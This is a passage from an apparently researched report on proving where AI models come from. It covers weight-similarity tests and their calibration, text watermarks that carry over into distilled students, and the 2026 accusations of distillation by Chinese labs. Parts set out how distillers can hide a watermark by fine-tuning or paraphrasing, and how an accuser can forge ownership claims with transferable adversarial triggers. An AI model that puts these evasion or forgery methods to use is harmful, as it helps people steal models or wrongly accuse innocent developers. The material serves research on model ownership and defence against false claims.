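A score of 0.927 is unusual among those twelve models, but the comparison is too small to show how unusual. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so even if all the other pairs were unrelated and scored lower, the lowest p-value the ranking could give would be 1/66, or 1.5%. Some other pairs also came close, with correlations as high as 0.9 within the Qwen family. Yoon and colleagues attribute the variation in that family to models that share training methods. In discussing a similar comparison of feed-forward weights, they call the chance of such a close match between independent models "extremely low" but never estimate it.

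The usual p-value for a correlation does not solve this problem, because it gives the probability of a correlation at least this strong between two curves with no relationship, whereas the weights of unrelated language models tend to vary with depth in similar ways. For two models with 48 layers, a correlation of 0.5 has a conventional p-value of about 0.0003, yet 0.5 is ordinary among the pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared.

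The researchers also checked models with a known origin. The curves of Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct were nearly identical to those of the Llama model it came from. Another model still resembled its parent after its developers had split the feed-forward layers into several parallel "experts", the kind of change the researchers suspected Huawei of making. These examples show that descendants score high, but they don't rule out high scores for unrelated models.

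*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) later tested the measure on a wider range of models. Models that shared a base scored high, as expected. But the scores of independently trained models overlapped substantially with those of models from the same series, such as the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, even at scores around 0.92. Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so their 0.92 may not be comparable to the 0.927 for Pangu. Their results still show that a high score can have causes other than copied weights.

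Their alternative replaces the standard deviation with the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When the weights average close to zero, the two differ only by a constant factor, which does not affect a correlation. The new measure separated independent models from same-series models better, probably in large part because it also includes three feed-forward matrices. It gives a similarity score rather than a p-value.

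The Pangu result is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove copying. Both models' weights were public, so a neutral party could have tried to match their hidden units as Zhu and colleagues do. Huawei would have found a very small p-value much harder to dismiss, though a large one would not have cleared the company, because nobody has shown that the matching still works after 13 trillion tokens of further training.

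### Solar Open and GLM

A dispute in South Korea shows how an uncalibrated score can mislead. Digital Today reports that on 1 January 2026 the head of the startup Sionic AI suggested that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a project to develop independent Korean models, and the first results were due that month. According to KoreaTechDesk, Upstage's chief executive answered the accusation at a public verification meeting in Seoul.

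The accusation concerned the LayerNorm weights, which scale the numbers passing through each layer. KoreaTechDesk gives their cosine similarity as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives 0.99. Neither figure is conclusive, because these weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive, which makes any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction.

For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.987, although one rises where the other falls. Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose correlation is −1.

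Sionic AI repeated its analysis with this correction and added two models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE is an independent model from Microsoft. The table gives the figures for the layer in which each pair was most similar.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 |
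| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and Solar | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar was no more similar to GLM than Microsoft's model was. Sionic AI withdrew its conclusion and wrote that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model descends from another, since they make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Testing a single unrelated model before making the accusation would have revealed the problem.

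### Llama3-V and shared behaviour

*modelDNA* describes Llama3-V, which its makers withdrew in 2024, as substantially copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Shared behaviour drew attention to the copying. Because the makers admitted it, nobody had to work out how often independent models would behave so similarly.

Without an admission, that calculation is essential, and Kuditipudi and colleagues show how it can go wrong. They applied an earlier method, which counts how often two models produce the same tokens, to a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. Ten unrelated models from other developers scored between 0.49 and 0.65. A fine-tuned copy of the Pythia model scored 0.77, but another Pythia model, trained independently on nearly the same data, scored 0.80.

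Compared with the ten unrelated models, the score of 0.80 has a p-value of about 10⁻⁵, so an owner using this method would have accused an innocent developer with great confidence. The calculation was correct, but the ten models were a poor comparison because none had such similar training data. An owner who relies on shared behaviour therefore needs to compare the suspect model with independent models trained on similar data, or look for behaviour that such data would not explain.

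### Calibrating a similarity score

An owner can turn any similarity score into a p-value by measuring it on enough pairs of independent models. If k of N such pairs score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 99 independent pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would take about a million pairs, far more than anyone could assemble from suitable models. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by making their comparison models from the owner's weights, and Kuditipudi and colleagues by using the random order of the training data.

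The pairs must also go through exactly the same procedure as the suspect. REEF (2024) compares two models' activations on a set of texts. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports that REEF's similarity between Llama 2 and the unrelated Mistral 7B was 0.20 with one set of texts and 0.68 with another. A threshold chosen on the first set would be meaningless on the second, and an accuser could pick whichever texts made the models look most alike.

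SELF uses only attention weights, so the owner does not have to choose any texts. It multiplies the matrices W_Q and W_K in two ways and takes the largest singular values of one product and the largest eigenvalues of the other. These values describe how strongly each product stretches different directions, and they stay the same when someone reorders the model's internal numbers or rewrites the two matrices without changing the attention scores. The owner then measures the distance between the two models' lists of values.

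In the main comparison, derivatives of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 had distances below 21, while unrelated models had distances above 34. On a benchmark of 65 models, a threshold of 24 gave 99.6% accuracy. This accuracy is somewhat optimistic because results on the same benchmark helped determine the threshold. A heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 had a distance of 23.25, just below the threshold.

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models shift their attention when one word in a prompt changes, for example from "parallel lines never intersect" to "parallel lines always intersect". With 60 pairs of prompts, derivatives typically scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22. Scores in between are harder to interpret. A model that had learned from the output probabilities of two models with other origins scored 0.80 and 0.79 against them. Without a suitable null distribution,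 an owner cannot say how often independent models would reach such scores.

*modelDNA* does the most to calibrate its results for everyday use. It combines four measures, including the one from the Pangu dispute, into a single probability and shows the scores of unrelated models beside every result. If it cannot calculate a measure, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data does not count as evidence of copying. It reports a match only if the probability is at least 0.90, and labels probabilities from 0.50 up to 0.90 suggestive but not conclusive.

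The tool can also examine merged models. Most merging methods combine the parents' weights in fixed proportions, so a sample y of the merged weights is approximately

y ≈ Σ αᵢ·xᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

where xᵢ is the matching sample from parent i and αᵢ is its share. *modelDNA* finds the shares that fit best. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered them to within 0.011. Adding a second parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even when the model has only one, so the tool reports a merge only if the remaining error shrinks by at least 30%.

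In a test on 15 public models with documented parents, *modelDNA* identified all 13 parents that it should have found and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with other models. But 107 comparisons are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were nearly 3%, which is far too high for screening all of Hugging Face, the tool would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in the test.

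## Detecting a model trained on another model's answers

If Birch trains a new model on the answers of Alder's model, it copies none of Alder's weights. Watermarks stored in those weights do not carry over, and tests of descent correctly classify the new model as independent. But the new model does learn from the text of the answers, so most methods for detecting distillation mark that text.

### How a text watermark works

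A language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token. A text watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices in a way that readers don't notice but the key's holder can measure. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe a widely used design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023:

1. The program feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a hash function. The result selects a "green list" containing a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, for example half.
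2. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against any other token by e^δ.
3. The model draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the program makes a new green list for the following one.

If δ is 0.5 and two tokens are equally likely but only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 62%. At the same δ, a non-green token with a probability of 99% keeps at least 98.4%. The mark therefore builds up where the wording is flexible and rarely changes a word that is nearly certain. A larger δ makes the mark stronger but distorts the text more.

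Another design, from Aaronson and Kirchner, avoids this distortion. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, explain that the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model assigns v the probability p_v, the program picks the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

For example, take two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% whose values of R are 0.5 and 0.8. The formula gives 0.31 for the first and 0.57 for the second, so the program picks the second. Averaged over all possible keys, it would pick the first token exactly 60% of the time. The chosen tokens tend to have high values of R, which someone with the key can check.

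With a single key, however, the same prompt always produces the same answer. TextSeal restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality between marked and unmarked text, and the mark did not lower the model's accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

Commercial services already watermark their text for other reasons. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched after 2 August 2026 to comply with European transparency rules, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method.

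### Why a student inherits the mark

Distillation trains the student to make the teacher's tokens more probable. If Alder's key favours "suggest" over "show" after the words "the results", Alder's model will write "suggest" unusually often there, and a student trained on its answers will learn the same preference. Researchers call this effect radioactivity. A 2024 paper led by Tom Sander demonstrated it in language models.

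Distortion-free watermarks are radioactive too. They preserve the model's probabilities only on average over many keys, but a service uses just one or two. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always favour the same next token, and a model trained on the answers can learn this bias.

The window, which is the number of preceding tokens the program uses, strongly affects how much of the mark the student learns. With a window of one, the same contexts recur constantly, so the student encounters each preference many times. It learns less with a window of three because any particular context is much rarer. But a short window also makes the teacher repeat its choices more often, so its text is less varied.

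### Counting favoured tokens

To test a suspect model, the owner collects its text, uses the key to recreate the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If the suspect learned nothing from marked text, the share of green tokens should be close to γ. For n independent tokens and an observed share g, the strength of the evidence is

z = (g − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

With half the vocabulary on the green list, 53% green tokens among 10,000 gives z = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6. An unrelated model would reach this value with probability about 10⁻⁹. The same 53% among 1,000 tokens gives z = 1.9 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is too weak to support an accusation.

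Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula that does not rely on the normal approximation:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

For the 10,000 tokens, this gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. If the suspect's weights are public, the owner can calculate the probability of a green token in each context instead of sampling one token.

Both formulas assume independent tokens, so the owner must first remove repeated text. For example, an innocent model might open 200 answers with the same ten-token phrase, in which eight tokens happen to be green. The phrase contributes 1,600 green tokens out of 2,000. If half of another 8,000 tokens are green, the total is 5,600 out of 10,000. This gives z = 12, which would appear to be overwhelming evidence against the developer. Counting the phrase only once leaves 4,008 green tokens out of 8,010, and z falls to 0.07.

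### Choosing tokens that a student will learn from

The green-list design raises all green tokens equally, even those that teach a student very little. Xu and colleagues instead estimate how much training on each token would increase a student's preference for green ones. They don't know which student a competitor will use, so they make the estimate with a stand-in model. If this model gives token t the probability q_t, they change the teacher's score for that token in proportion to

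Δ_t = q_t · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t · L if it is not

where L is the total probability of all green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "show" 50%, "suggest" 40% and "hint" 10%, and only "suggest" is not green. L is then 0.6, and the changes are +0.20 for "show", −0.24 for "suggest" and +0.04 for "hint". The ordinary green-list design would raise "show" and "hint" by the same amount.

In tests on maths problems, dialogue and programming, this gave stronger evidence for the same loss of quality. At one level of teacher accuracy on GSM8K, the p-value was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary green list. A p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence by itself, but under the cautious formula, doubling the number of tested contexts would square it to 0.0001 if the share of green tokens stayed the same.

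### Testing a student through its interface

Counting green tokens works poorly when the owner can only query the suspect and the mark uses a long window. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for a broader trace. They found that training on marked text moves a student's weights slightly in a direction that depends on the key. A tester without access to the weights can look for signs of this movement in the student's answers:

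1. The owner chooses a subject, such as maths, and has the teacher answer 512 questions with the real key. The teacher then answers them again with each of 999 decoy keys that it never used in service.
2. The owner asks the suspect model other questions on the same subject.
3. For each set of answers, the owner calculates how the weights of a small "probe" model would have to change to make those answers more probable. The result is a direction in the space of the probe's weights.
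4. The owner removes the parts of these directions that unmarked models share, such as general habits of mathematical writing.
5. The owner ranks all 1,000 keys by the cosine similarity between their directions and the suspect's. If the real key comes first, the p-value is 1/1,000.

If the suspect model never learned from marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. The p-value is therefore exact, for the same reason as in Zhu and colleagues' test with shuffled copies.

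Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students for each window length, using 24 starting models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights. Each student learned from 1,900 maths solutions written by the teacher, a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test identified 79% of the students when the window was one token and 45% when it was three. Counting favoured tokens instead identified 29% and 1.3% respectively.

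Avoiding detection usually, but not always, means giving up the benefit of distillation. Chang and colleagues argue for this trade-off because most of the students that escaped had failed to learn the task. However, one group of students, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 87% on GSM8K, and the test identified only 24% of them with the three-token window.

The test also worked with other watermarks. With SynthID and a three-token window, it identified 78% of student models of one type at the same false-alarm rate.

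Two other results matter more for commercial disputes. The first is that detection depends on asking questions close to the student's training data. The test identified 83% of one set of students using new questions from the collection they had trained on, even with an unfamiliar system prompt. This fell to 38% and 10% with two other maths collections, and to 1% with ordinary chat. The test was set to allow a 1% false-alarm rate, so the chat result is no better than chance.

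Second, most of the student's training examples need to carry the mark. In a training set of fixed size, detection was no better than chance when 10% or less of the examples were marked, and it exceeded 90% only when at least 75% were. A developer who combines answers from several teachers with its own data could easily stay below that level. This also gives some protection to honest developers, who may collect a few marked texts from public websites without querying the teacher.

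### Paraphrasing and further training

A developer who suspects a watermark can rewrite the teacher's answers before training the student on them, or train the student further on unmarked text. The table shows how such steps affected Chang and colleagues' test with a three-token window and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The last column gives the change in the student's GSM8K score.

| What the developer did | Students identified | Change in accuracy (points) |
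|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | – |
| Stored the weights in 8 bits | 99% | −0.7 |
| Removed the smallest 10% of weights | 94% | +6.6 |
| Stored the weights in 4 bits | 25% | −25.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 93% | +0.5 |
| Further training on maths in eight languages | 4% | +6.0 |
| Further training on code and science | 1% | +2.4 |
| Mild paraphrasing before training | 70% | more than +8 |
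| Moderate or aggressive paraphrasing | 0% | more than +8 |

Mild compression and reinforcement learning barely affected the test. It missed many students whose weights were stored in 4 bits, but this storage ruined their accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on code and science examples made the test miss nearly all students and improved their maths. The fine-tuning set was no larger than the original set of 1,900 solutions, so this would take a thief little effort. Shortening the window, even to one, does not solve the problem. Further training on code and science still reduced detection to 1%, and moderate paraphrasing reduced it to zero.

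Chang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning hides the watermark in the student's text but leaves it in the weights. They cite a test that reads the student's probabilities directly and still identified 95% of students after the code and science training. But the test used the exact texts the students had learned from, and it did much worse on new ones. As they acknowledge in their appendix, it shows that the students still have those texts memorized, not that the watermark survives.

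An owner might have some of those texts, because it can log the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. If the suspect model's weights are public, the owner could use those logs for a stronger test than sending the model questions through an interface.

### Marks in the teacher's behaviour

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) mark the teacher's behaviour rather than its word choice. A hidden system prompt makes the teacher end its answers with a question about the user's situation or purpose. A student trained on these answers learns to ask such questions too, and the owner checks how often the suspect model does so.

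The experiment used 63 student models from three families, all trained on answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Another language model checked whether 35,343 replies showed the teacher's habit. The main measure was relative transfer, the student's rate divided by the teacher's. If the teacher asks a question in 91% of its replies and the student in 81%, relative transfer is 89%. Relative transfer was 88.9% for Gemma students, 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen. A weaker version, which marked only about 20% of the training examples, also raised the rate above that of unmarked students.

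Paraphrasing the users' prompts before sending them to the teacher reduced the teacher's habit to about 66% of its usual rate. Students trained on the resulting answers showed the habit at between 21% and 112% of that reduced rate. But Yang and colleagues did not test what happens when a developer rewrites the answers, and a developer who notices the questions could delete them.

The marking seems to affect users little. In a study with 20 people, ratings of the marked versions stayed within 0.22 of a step of the unmarked version's. The bigger problem is that chatbots commonly ask questions. A secret key lets an owner calculate how often an unrelated model would match by chance, but the owner can't calculate this for a habit that any developer may have encouraged. The habit is therefore better suited to raising suspicion of distillation than to proving it.

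### When nobody marked the text

Owners who published no marked text can still test whether their model predicts a suspect's answers better than other models do. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) describes such a test, DistillTrace, for models that work with both images and text. It relies on the observation that a teacher usually assigns high probabilities to what its students write. The owner asks the suspect questions about the relevant task, then compares the probabilities that the teacher and a set of reference models assign to the replies. This comparison corrects for easy questions and shared training data, either of which can make an unrelated model's replies predictable.

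As with the similar comparison for derivatives described earlier, the result is only as good as the reference models.

Student models can also pick up a teacher's traits by accident. Yang and colleagues cite research in which this happened even when the training data contained no meaningful language. The traits transferred only when the teacher and student had started from the same weights, so this effect would not help detect copying by a competitor with its own base model.

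### The accusations of 2026

The evidence that US companies and officials made public in 2026 included none of these tests. Anthropic gave the most detailed account in February. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the company said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

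Anthropic's evidence in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* came from account records. Anthropic attributed one campaign to Moonshot because details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It linked another to MiniMax through similar details and the servers involved, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax's campaign switched to it within 24 hours.

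OpenAI gave similar evidence about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs and found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, Anthropic's most powerful public model at the time, to develop Kimi K3. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," wrote Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026). He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, but his post did not include the information he cited. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the government could impose sanctions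 on Chinese developers if proof of copying emerged.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). Several AI researchers also criticised the lack of evidence. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that China rejected the accusation and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently.

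Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but it does not rule out a short round of fine-tuning on them just before the release. Chang and colleagues' much smaller students learned from only 1,900 answers each, and MiniMax's reported switch within 24 hours suggests that a prepared developer can quickly start collecting a new model's answers.

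Moonshot released K3's weights, but Anthropic's text watermark cannot settle this dispute because it applies only to models launched after 2 August, too late for the answers Moonshot allegedly used. Even for newer models, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic limits the watermark detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and to selected companies checking their own Claude outputs.

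In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a widely used, neutral technique.

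The October reports concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on it. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 as the models that reportedly benefited. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI had not commented by the following day, according to the Thai news site RYT9. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the allegations rested largely on anonymous sources and statements from US providers, with no public technical evidence to verify them.

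Outside researchers have also suggested that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from US models, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

Account records can show who collected a model's answers and how many, but not whether the collector trained a particular model on them. A watermark found in a student model shows that its developer trained it on marked text, but not who collected that text or whether they had permission. A convincing case would combine account records with tests of the student's behaviour. Outsiders have seen only the accusers' summaries of the records, so they cannot check whether the attribution is right.

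### Why the law is unclear

Developers do not object to distillation in general. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often involves covert or indirect access. Kratsios made a similar distinction when he accused Moonshot.

The legal dispute is over what an unauthorised distiller takes. The researchers Shen quotes argue that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, so training on it does not steal intellectual property. But US officials describe the practice as theft of proprietary technology, which suggests they are concerned with the capability behind the answers rather than the text.

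Providers can also rely on their terms of service. Xu and colleagues mention claims that some developers distil competitors' models in breach of such terms. A contract claim avoids the question of who owns the answers, but the provider has to connect the developer to an account whose holder accepted the terms. Chang and colleagues note that distillers spread their requests across many accounts and third-party resellers, which makes that connection harder to prove. Alder would therefore need good account records for a contract claim, even if it found its watermark in Birch's model.

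## False ownership claims and what cryptography can do about them

Evidence from a model's behaviour is easier to fake than a digital signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. A classifier labels every picture it receives, so somebody who searches long enough can find pictures that another developer's model labels in a particular way, then present them as their own secret watermark.

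A thief might falsely claim ownership of a copied model, hoping to win it from its owner or at least leave a court unsure whose it is. An accuser might also falsely claim a competitor's independently trained model. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tried to stop thieves from hiding a watermark and have paid much less attention to dishonest accusers.

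The thief has the easier task because he can work backwards from the stolen model. He can recover the owner's triggers and present them as his own, train a second set into the model, or search for inputs that already give suitable answers. A second working watermark is enough to confuse a court, so he does not need to remove the owner's.

### Committing to the evidence before release

Cryptography cannot stop people from finding such inputs, but it can show that a claimant chose theirs before seeing the disputed model. Adi and colleagues' scheme already included commitments to the triggers. The owner also needs a public record of the date. In one simple version, the owner computes

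c = H(r ‖ name ‖ H(model file) ‖ inputs ‖ answers ‖ threshold)

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data and r is a long random number. The owner publishes only c, in a log that records when it arrived. Without r, anyone who guessed the secret inputs could confirm the guess by hashing it. In a dispute the owner reveals everything inside the brackets to a judge, who recomputes c.

Including the owner's name matters because, as Boenisch notes, a watermark not linked to its owner's identity can help the owner recognise a stolen copy but is of little use in court.

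A dated commitment defeats a thief's ownership claim as long as the owner publishes it before anyone else can get the model. The thief needs the model to find or plant his own triggers, so his commitment will carry a later date. The owner's commitment also prevents him from reporting only the triggers that happened to match. According to Liu and colleagues, most published schemes do not mention timestamps, and some do not mention commitments.

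A commitment's date does not show that the claimant chose the inputs honestly. A claimant could publish thousands of commitments and open only the one that happens to fit. A claimant can also prepare inputs that will produce the same answers from many models, including models that nobody has trained yet.

### Inputs that fool many models

An adversarial example is a picture with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Changes that fool one classifier often fool others trained for the same task. Liu and colleagues used this to make false accusations that pass the timestamp check:

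1. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what a competitor would use, along with two to ten independent helper models.
2. The accuser takes 100 pictures and adjusts their pixels slightly until these models mislabel them.
3. The accuser commits to the pictures and the wrong labels, and gets a timestamp.
4. When a competitor releases a model, the accuser claims it.

They tried this on six schemes. A judge in such a case needs a threshold for the share of matches. The moderate threshold in the table is the average of the match rates of independent models and real copies, and the strict one is the lowest rate among real copies. In DAWN, a service gives wrong labels to a few of its customers' queries, so that any model trained on the answers learns the wrong labels. For dataset inference, the figures are a rescaled measure of how differently the model treats two sets of data.

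| Scheme | CIFAR-10 thresholds (moderate, strict) | CIFAR-10 false claim | Amazon thresholds (moderate, strict) | Amazon false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures, random labels | 29.0, 48.0 | 94.3 | 42.4, 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Entangled marks | 32.9, 64.0 | 69.3 | 2.9, 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Triggers disguised as ordinary pictures | 61.5, 100 | 94.3 | 55.5, 56.0 | 68.4 |
| DAWN | 38.5, 76.0 | 69.3 | 26.0, 45.0 | 68.0 |
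| Adversarial examples meant to fool only copies | 57.5, 87.0 | 94.3 | 28.5, 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4, 72.8 | 100 | 14.1, 8.2 | 99.9 |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for the hardest case, in which the accuser and the victim used different architectures and different training pictures. The Amazon figures are for Rekognition, a commercial service that detects features of faces. Liu and colleagues knew nothing about its design or training data.

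Every false claim passed the moderate threshold, including those in a third test on ten ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, the strict threshold stopped the claims against DAWN and the disguised triggers. But for disguised triggers that threshold was 100%, so a thief could escape it by changing a single answer. The Amazon result is less striking because that task had only two labels, so pictures that merely confused the service would match about half the time.

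The attack takes little computation. Making the triggers took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor, and making the ten helper models for CIFAR-10 took about three hours in total. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the victim's. On CIFAR-10, an accuser's model with 75% accuracy passed every moderate threshold against a victim's model with 86.3%. These tests all used image models, so it is less clear how easily an accuser could do the same with questions for a language model.

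Some newer methods compare two models' outputs on test pictures instead of looking for particular wrong answers. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacks these methods by making the pictures unusually easy, so that every competent model labels them correctly with high confidence and the models' outputs look alike. On a collection of dog pictures, this reduced the average distance to independent models under the ModelDiff method from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 for real copies. Under another method, Zest, independent models moved closer but stayed further away than the copies.

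Their remedy is to choose a target pattern of +1s and −1s in advance and adjust the test pictures until the owner's model produces it. A suspect model then has to reproduce that pattern, not merely resemble the owner's model. In their tests, this stopped every false claim, identified every reused model and raised no false alarms.

### Who should choose the triggers

Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the accuser's freedom to choose the triggers. They consider several ways to limit it.

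A judge could train some independent models and reject any claim that would also identify those models as stolen. In *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, the slides for the same study, Szyller adds that the judge could reuse these models in many disputes. But an accuser who files repeated claims could learn how the judge's models behave and design triggers that do not match them, so each claim should carry a fee or other burden for the accuser.

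The scheme could instead require the accuser to prove that they followed its procedure for making triggers. This fails for watermarks, because the accuser freely chooses the starting pictures, which may already be adversarial. For methods that search a finished model for distinctive inputs, the proof would have to cover the model's entire training, which takes far too much computation.

Innocent developers could also train their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the accuser's matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the moderate threshold of 29% for random labels on abstract pictures. It also lowered the accuracy of the innocent developer's model from 86.3% to 83.1%.

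The most direct solution is for the judge to choose the triggers. For watermarks, every developer would then have to contact the judge before releasing a model. This solution would not work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers. Szyller suggests that DAWN's customers sign their queries so that the accuser cannot alter them later, which works unless a customer colludes with the accuser.

For watermarks, the judge should only need to choose the labels. The developer commits to 100 pictures, a public registry then draws one of ten labels at random for each, and the developer trains the model on the labelled pictures. However the developer chose the pictures, an unrelated model has about a 6 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of matching 50 or more of the labels. The accuser in Liu and colleagues' work succeeds by choosing pictures and labels together, which this order prevents.

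### Triggers from a hash chain

A hash function can also take away the choice of pictures. In Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, the owner starts with a secret seed K and applies a one-way function F again and again:

B_L = F(K), B_{L−1} = F(B_L), …, B₁ = F(B₂)

Each trigger is a picture that looks like random noise. Its label comes from the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit for each trigger. If there are ten classes and the signature begins 7, 0, 3, then the first three triggers get the labels 7, 0 and 3.

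An attacker can adjust a picture's pixels until a model gives the right label, but the picture will then no longer fit the chain. Adversarial examples, including those that fool many models, are therefore useless to a forger. The chain also lets the owner reveal some triggers and save the rest for later disputes, because anyone who receives B₂₀ can compute B₁₉ down to B₁, but not B₂₁.

Marking a classifier lowered its accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and hardly affected training time. Of the five watermarks that Choi and colleagues compared, only ChainMarks resisted forgery. They acknowledge that distillation and transfer learning, which adapts a model to a new task, can still remove ChainMarks.

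Choi and colleagues accept 14 matches among 100 triggers as proof, which is too low a threshold. They calculate that a random guess would match at least that many with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹². But classifiers sort noise very unevenly. One CIFAR-10 model put 99.6% of 10 million noise pictures into a single class and none into five of the others. The calculation in effect assumes that the favoured class appears exactly ten times among the 100 labels. In a random signature, it appears at least 14 times about 12% of the time, and nearly all the triggers with that label would match.

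A forger who could try a million signatures would expect about one to contain the favoured class at least 27 times. Requiring 50 matches would prevent this, and marked CIFAR-10 models still matched 67% of their triggers on average after the attacks. The labels should also come from a real signature made with a private key. Choi and colleagues suggest that a hash of the owner's name could be used, but anyone can compute that hash.

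### Passports bound to the owner

Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, bind the mark to a "passport", a list of numbers that certain layers of the model need in order to scale their results correctly. With random passports, one CIFAR-10 classifier was right only about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The layers' weights also convert the passport into positive and negative numbers whose signs spell out a code:

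code = CH(m, r)

Here m is a hash of the passport, r is a certificate containing the owner's copyright notice, and CH is a chameleon hash. A chameleon hash works like any other hash, except that the holder of a secret key can take any new m′ and find an r′ that gives the same result. The owner can therefore give every customer a different passport and certificate for the same code without retraining the whole model. Producing five customer versions took between 6 and 11 minutes. In one test, each version's accuracy fell below 21% with another customer's passport, so the owner can identify the source of a leak by checking which passport the leaked copy works with.

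In a dispute, the court inserts the claimant's passport layers into the suspect model and checks four things:

- The model works accurately with the claimant's passport.
- At least 95% of the code's bits are correct.
- The passport and certificate hash to that code.
- The certificate decodes to a readable copyright notice. A customer's certificate decodes to gibberish, because the owner calculated it to fit.

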